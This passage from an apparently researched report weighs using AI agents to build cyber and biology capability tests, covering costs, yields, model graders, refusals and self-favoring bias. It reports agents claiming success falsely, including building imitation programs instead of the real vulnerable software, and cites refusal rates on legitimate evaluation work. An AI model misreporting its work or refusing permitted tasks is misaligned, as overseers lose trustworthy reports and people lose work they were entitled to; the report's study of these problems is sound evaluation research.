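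The agents did worse on 554 more recent vulnerabilities. They reported success on 499, but manual checks rejected 187 of those. In 94 cases, the agents had built an imitation of the vulnerable program instead of using the real one. The real software was unavailable for 42 of these, but in other cases an agent had rejected it as too complex, and agents later in the process tended to accept that reason.

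Of the 554 tasks, 312 (56%) passed. Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 66.2%, which matches the rate without 83 cases: the 42 with unavailable software, 35 that failed because of the team's own scripts, and six with outside problems such as network failures. The lower figure is better for planning a budget, since similar problems will probably come up again.

Even with this many failures, the saving could be large. If a person needed an hour to check each of the 499 reported successes, each usable task would take 1.6 hours of labor. At two hours per check, it would take 3.2 hours, still far below CVE-Bench's midpoint of 14.5 hours. The comparison is rough because these tasks test repair, while CVE-Bench tests attack.

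Luo and colleagues also tried using a model to check the tasks. Their first version wrongly accepted 16 faulty tasks in a trial of 70. After they gave it detailed criteria and told it to ignore the other agents' justifications, it agreed with human reviewers on all 500 tasks in a later comparison. This is promising, but the team had written the criteria after studying the agents' failures, so the model might still miss new kinds of failure.

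Teams can also filter out most bad tasks before an expert sees them. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) started with flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in open-source software. Each flaw came with an input that triggers it, so nobody had to write an exploit. Automatic filters left about 1,200 candidates, and agents then found and ran the software developers' own tests for about 800 of them. Experts accepted 74% of these, which produced the first 615 tasks. The set has since grown to 920. Shi and colleagues found that expert review was necessary to keep the quality high. If each review took half an hour, reviewing 800 candidates would take 400 hours, or 39 minutes per accepted task.

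The models cost little compared with expert time. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) puts the average cost of reproducing a known vulnerability at about $2 when the agents succeed and up to $4 when they fail. *SecProbe* (2026), which uses a cheaper model, estimates $0.64 per task, or about $226 for 353 tasks. At $100 an hour, half an hour of a specialist's time costs $50, more than 75 times *SecProbe*'s estimate for building a task. Running nine models on all 353 tasks would cost about $5,000.

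*ReproBench* (2026) directly tests whether an agent can build the environment itself, given only a vulnerability's identifier. The results could help a team choose an agent for the job.

### Grading answers

RAND built an automatic grader for written answers about laboratory techniques. Biologists prepared 48 questions, each with a checklist of 1 to 22 points that a good answer should contain. Three biologists with doctorates graded a set of answers, and RAND compared their grades with those of a model that used the same checklists. In its 2025 report, RAND found preliminary signs that the grader was as accurate as the experts and called for a more rigorous study. RAND also used the grader to score 11 models, of which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now long outdated, scored highest.

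In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a second RAND team (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs for such a grader. The simplest, which gives a model the whole rubric in a single request, produced the most reliable results. With this design, GPT-4.1's grades on the 48 biology answers differed from the experts' average by 12% of the scale, or about 1.2 points on a ten-point checklist. Claude 3.5 Haiku's grades differed by 26%.

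Three research assistants who had taken no biology beyond introductory courses were off by about 19%. The difference between their error and GPT-4.1's was not statistically significant in the strictest analysis. GPT-4.1 graded all 48 answers in 16 seconds for $0.16, while each assistant took four hours and cost $240.

These savings depend on having expert grades to check the AI grader against. If the biologists worked at the assistants' pace of five minutes per answer, grading 48 answers three times took them 12 hours. That is little time if the grader then works for every later model, but it may not. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly weak model. A leading model's mistakes are probably subtler, and a grader that catches obvious omissions could miss them. Experts should therefore grade a sample of answers from each new model.

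Having experts grade only a sample of responses would still save a lot of time. Grading the 942 responses in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark's pilot took an estimated 250 to 500 expert hours. If experts graded a tenth of them and a program graded the rest, expert time would fall to 25 to 50 hours, saving 1.4 to 2.8 person-months per model tested. Someone would first have to write rubrics for the prompts.

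AISI already scores long scientific answers with a panel of models that follow guidance written by experts. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a program checks whether an agent broke into the target, and a model then reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the agent used the intended flaw. An audit of the original CyberGym needed security specialists to make that judgment. Lee and Brumley avoided model judges in ExploitBench because they considered such judges biased and inaccurate. A reasonable compromise is to let a program decide whenever it can, and have a model pick out suspicious passes for a person to examine.

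### Decisions that still need people

A model that can write a correct answer key without any source can already answer the question. If a test is meant to be too hard for the model, the answers have to come from a publication, a specialist or an experiment. Two models agreeing on an answer is weak evidence that it is correct, since they may have learned the same mistake.

Judging relevance is also hard to delegate to AI. A model can compare a draft with a written threat model, but experts have to decide what belongs in the threat model. Without expert guidance, agents may also favor tests that are easy to build. Luo and colleagues' selection method gave lower scores to vulnerabilities that required proprietary software or special hardware, because the agents could not reproduce them. That was sensible for their purpose, but an attacker might care most about those systems.

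A model could help with information-hazard review by flagging items that a tired reviewer might miss. It should not be able to approve an item alone or overrule a person who objects, because the people responsible for a release need to understand what is in it.

### The saving per question

The earlier biology estimate allowed six hours per draft, four for writing and two for checking. If AI cut the specialist's writing time to one hour, spent choosing a source and editing, and the two reviews stayed the same, the labor per draft would fall by half, to three hours.

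The labor per final question also depends on the yield. At a yield of 0.5, the labor falls from 12 hours to six. If the AI drafts are worse and the yield drops to 0.25, the labor rises back to 12 hours.

| Method | Hours per draft reviewed | Yield | Hours per final question | Person-months for 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists write | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 29 |
| AI drafts, same yield | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 18 |
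| AI drafts, lower yield | 3 | 0.25 | 12 | 29 |
| AI drafts, automatic screening first | 3 | 0.74 | 4.1 | 14 |

The last column includes the human baseline and fixed work, which AI drafting leaves unchanged. The last row uses the acceptance rate from Shi and colleagues' cyber tasks and assumes people spend no time on drafts the software rejects. The acceptance rate may be lower for biology questions, because software can't run a question to see whether it works.

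Slower checking can also cancel the gain. If plausible errors in AI drafts raise the time for each check from one hour to 2.5, the labor per draft returns to six hours, even with the same yield.

AI drafting alone doesn't shorten the project, which still takes 39 weeks because the 15 validators need 16 weeks for their checks however quickly AI writes the drafts. To finish sooner, the 30 authors would have to spend their spare hours checking each other's drafts. All 45 people could then finish the writing and checking in eight weeks, which would shorten the project to 31 weeks. At the lower yield, the original 15 validators would need 32 weeks to check 1,200 drafts. The project would then take 55 weeks, so AI drafting could delay a test even though it appears to cost the same.

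### Refusals

Models may refuse to write hazardous questions or build attacks, which would reduce the expert time they save. In 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, but only 0.37% of the time in the team's software, perhaps because the team's instructions made the legitimate purpose clear. Most of the other agents never refused. Luo and colleagues did not attribute any of their agents' 55 reported failures to refusals.

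This evidence is reassuring for work on publicly known software flaws, but less so for biology, given the refusals in ABC-Bench and the blocked requests in BioSecBench-Refusal. An outside group without access to a non-refusing version of a leading model could run an openly available model on its own computers. This would also keep sensitive drafts away from other companies, but the model would probably be weaker.

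Teams can avoid many refusals by giving AI only the harmless parts, such as writing questions about published research on safe organisms or building the software for formatting and scoring. Specialists would then write the most sensitive items themselves. Those items may well be the most informative, and AI would save the least time on them even though few experts are available to write them.

### Tests that favor the model that wrote them

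A second objection is that a model may do unusually well on a test it helped to write. It may draft questions on subjects it handles well, or put its own mistakes into the answer key. In LabSafety Bench, GPT-4o drafted the text questions and also got the highest score on them, 86.6%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 84.5%. But GPT-4o may have been the best of the models tested. It did not come first on either of the open-ended tests it helped to draft, though the smaller GPT-4o-mini led one of them.

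Zhou and colleagues looked for bias by comparing 62 image questions from university courses with 71 they adapted from the AI-drafted set. They found no consistent advantage for either kind. But with scores around 80% and so few questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate bias. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 490 questions of each kind.

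The cyber results are somewhat more reassuring. Luo and colleagues built their tasks mainly with Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the two highest scores. But the same two models also led a smaller comparison of six models on repair tasks built by security experts. They could therefore have led without favoritism, although it may have widened their lead.

A model can produce a test that it would mostly fail, provided it builds the tasks from information that is withheld during the test, such as bug reports. In BountyBench, the best agent at exploiting flaws succeeded 67.5% of the time with the full bug report, but found only 5% of the flaws without it.

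The more serious danger is that the drafting model's mistakes get into the answer key, because a more capable model would lose points for correct answers. Checking every answer against an outside source removes most of this risk. Teams can also divide the drafting among models from several developers and compare each model's scores on its own questions with its scores on the rest.

Dev and colleagues note that models used as graders tend to prefer their own answers. Using models from several developers should reduce this bias, but it won't remove preferences the models share, such as one for long answers. The experts who grade a sample should therefore not know which model wrote each answer or what grade the model graders gave it.
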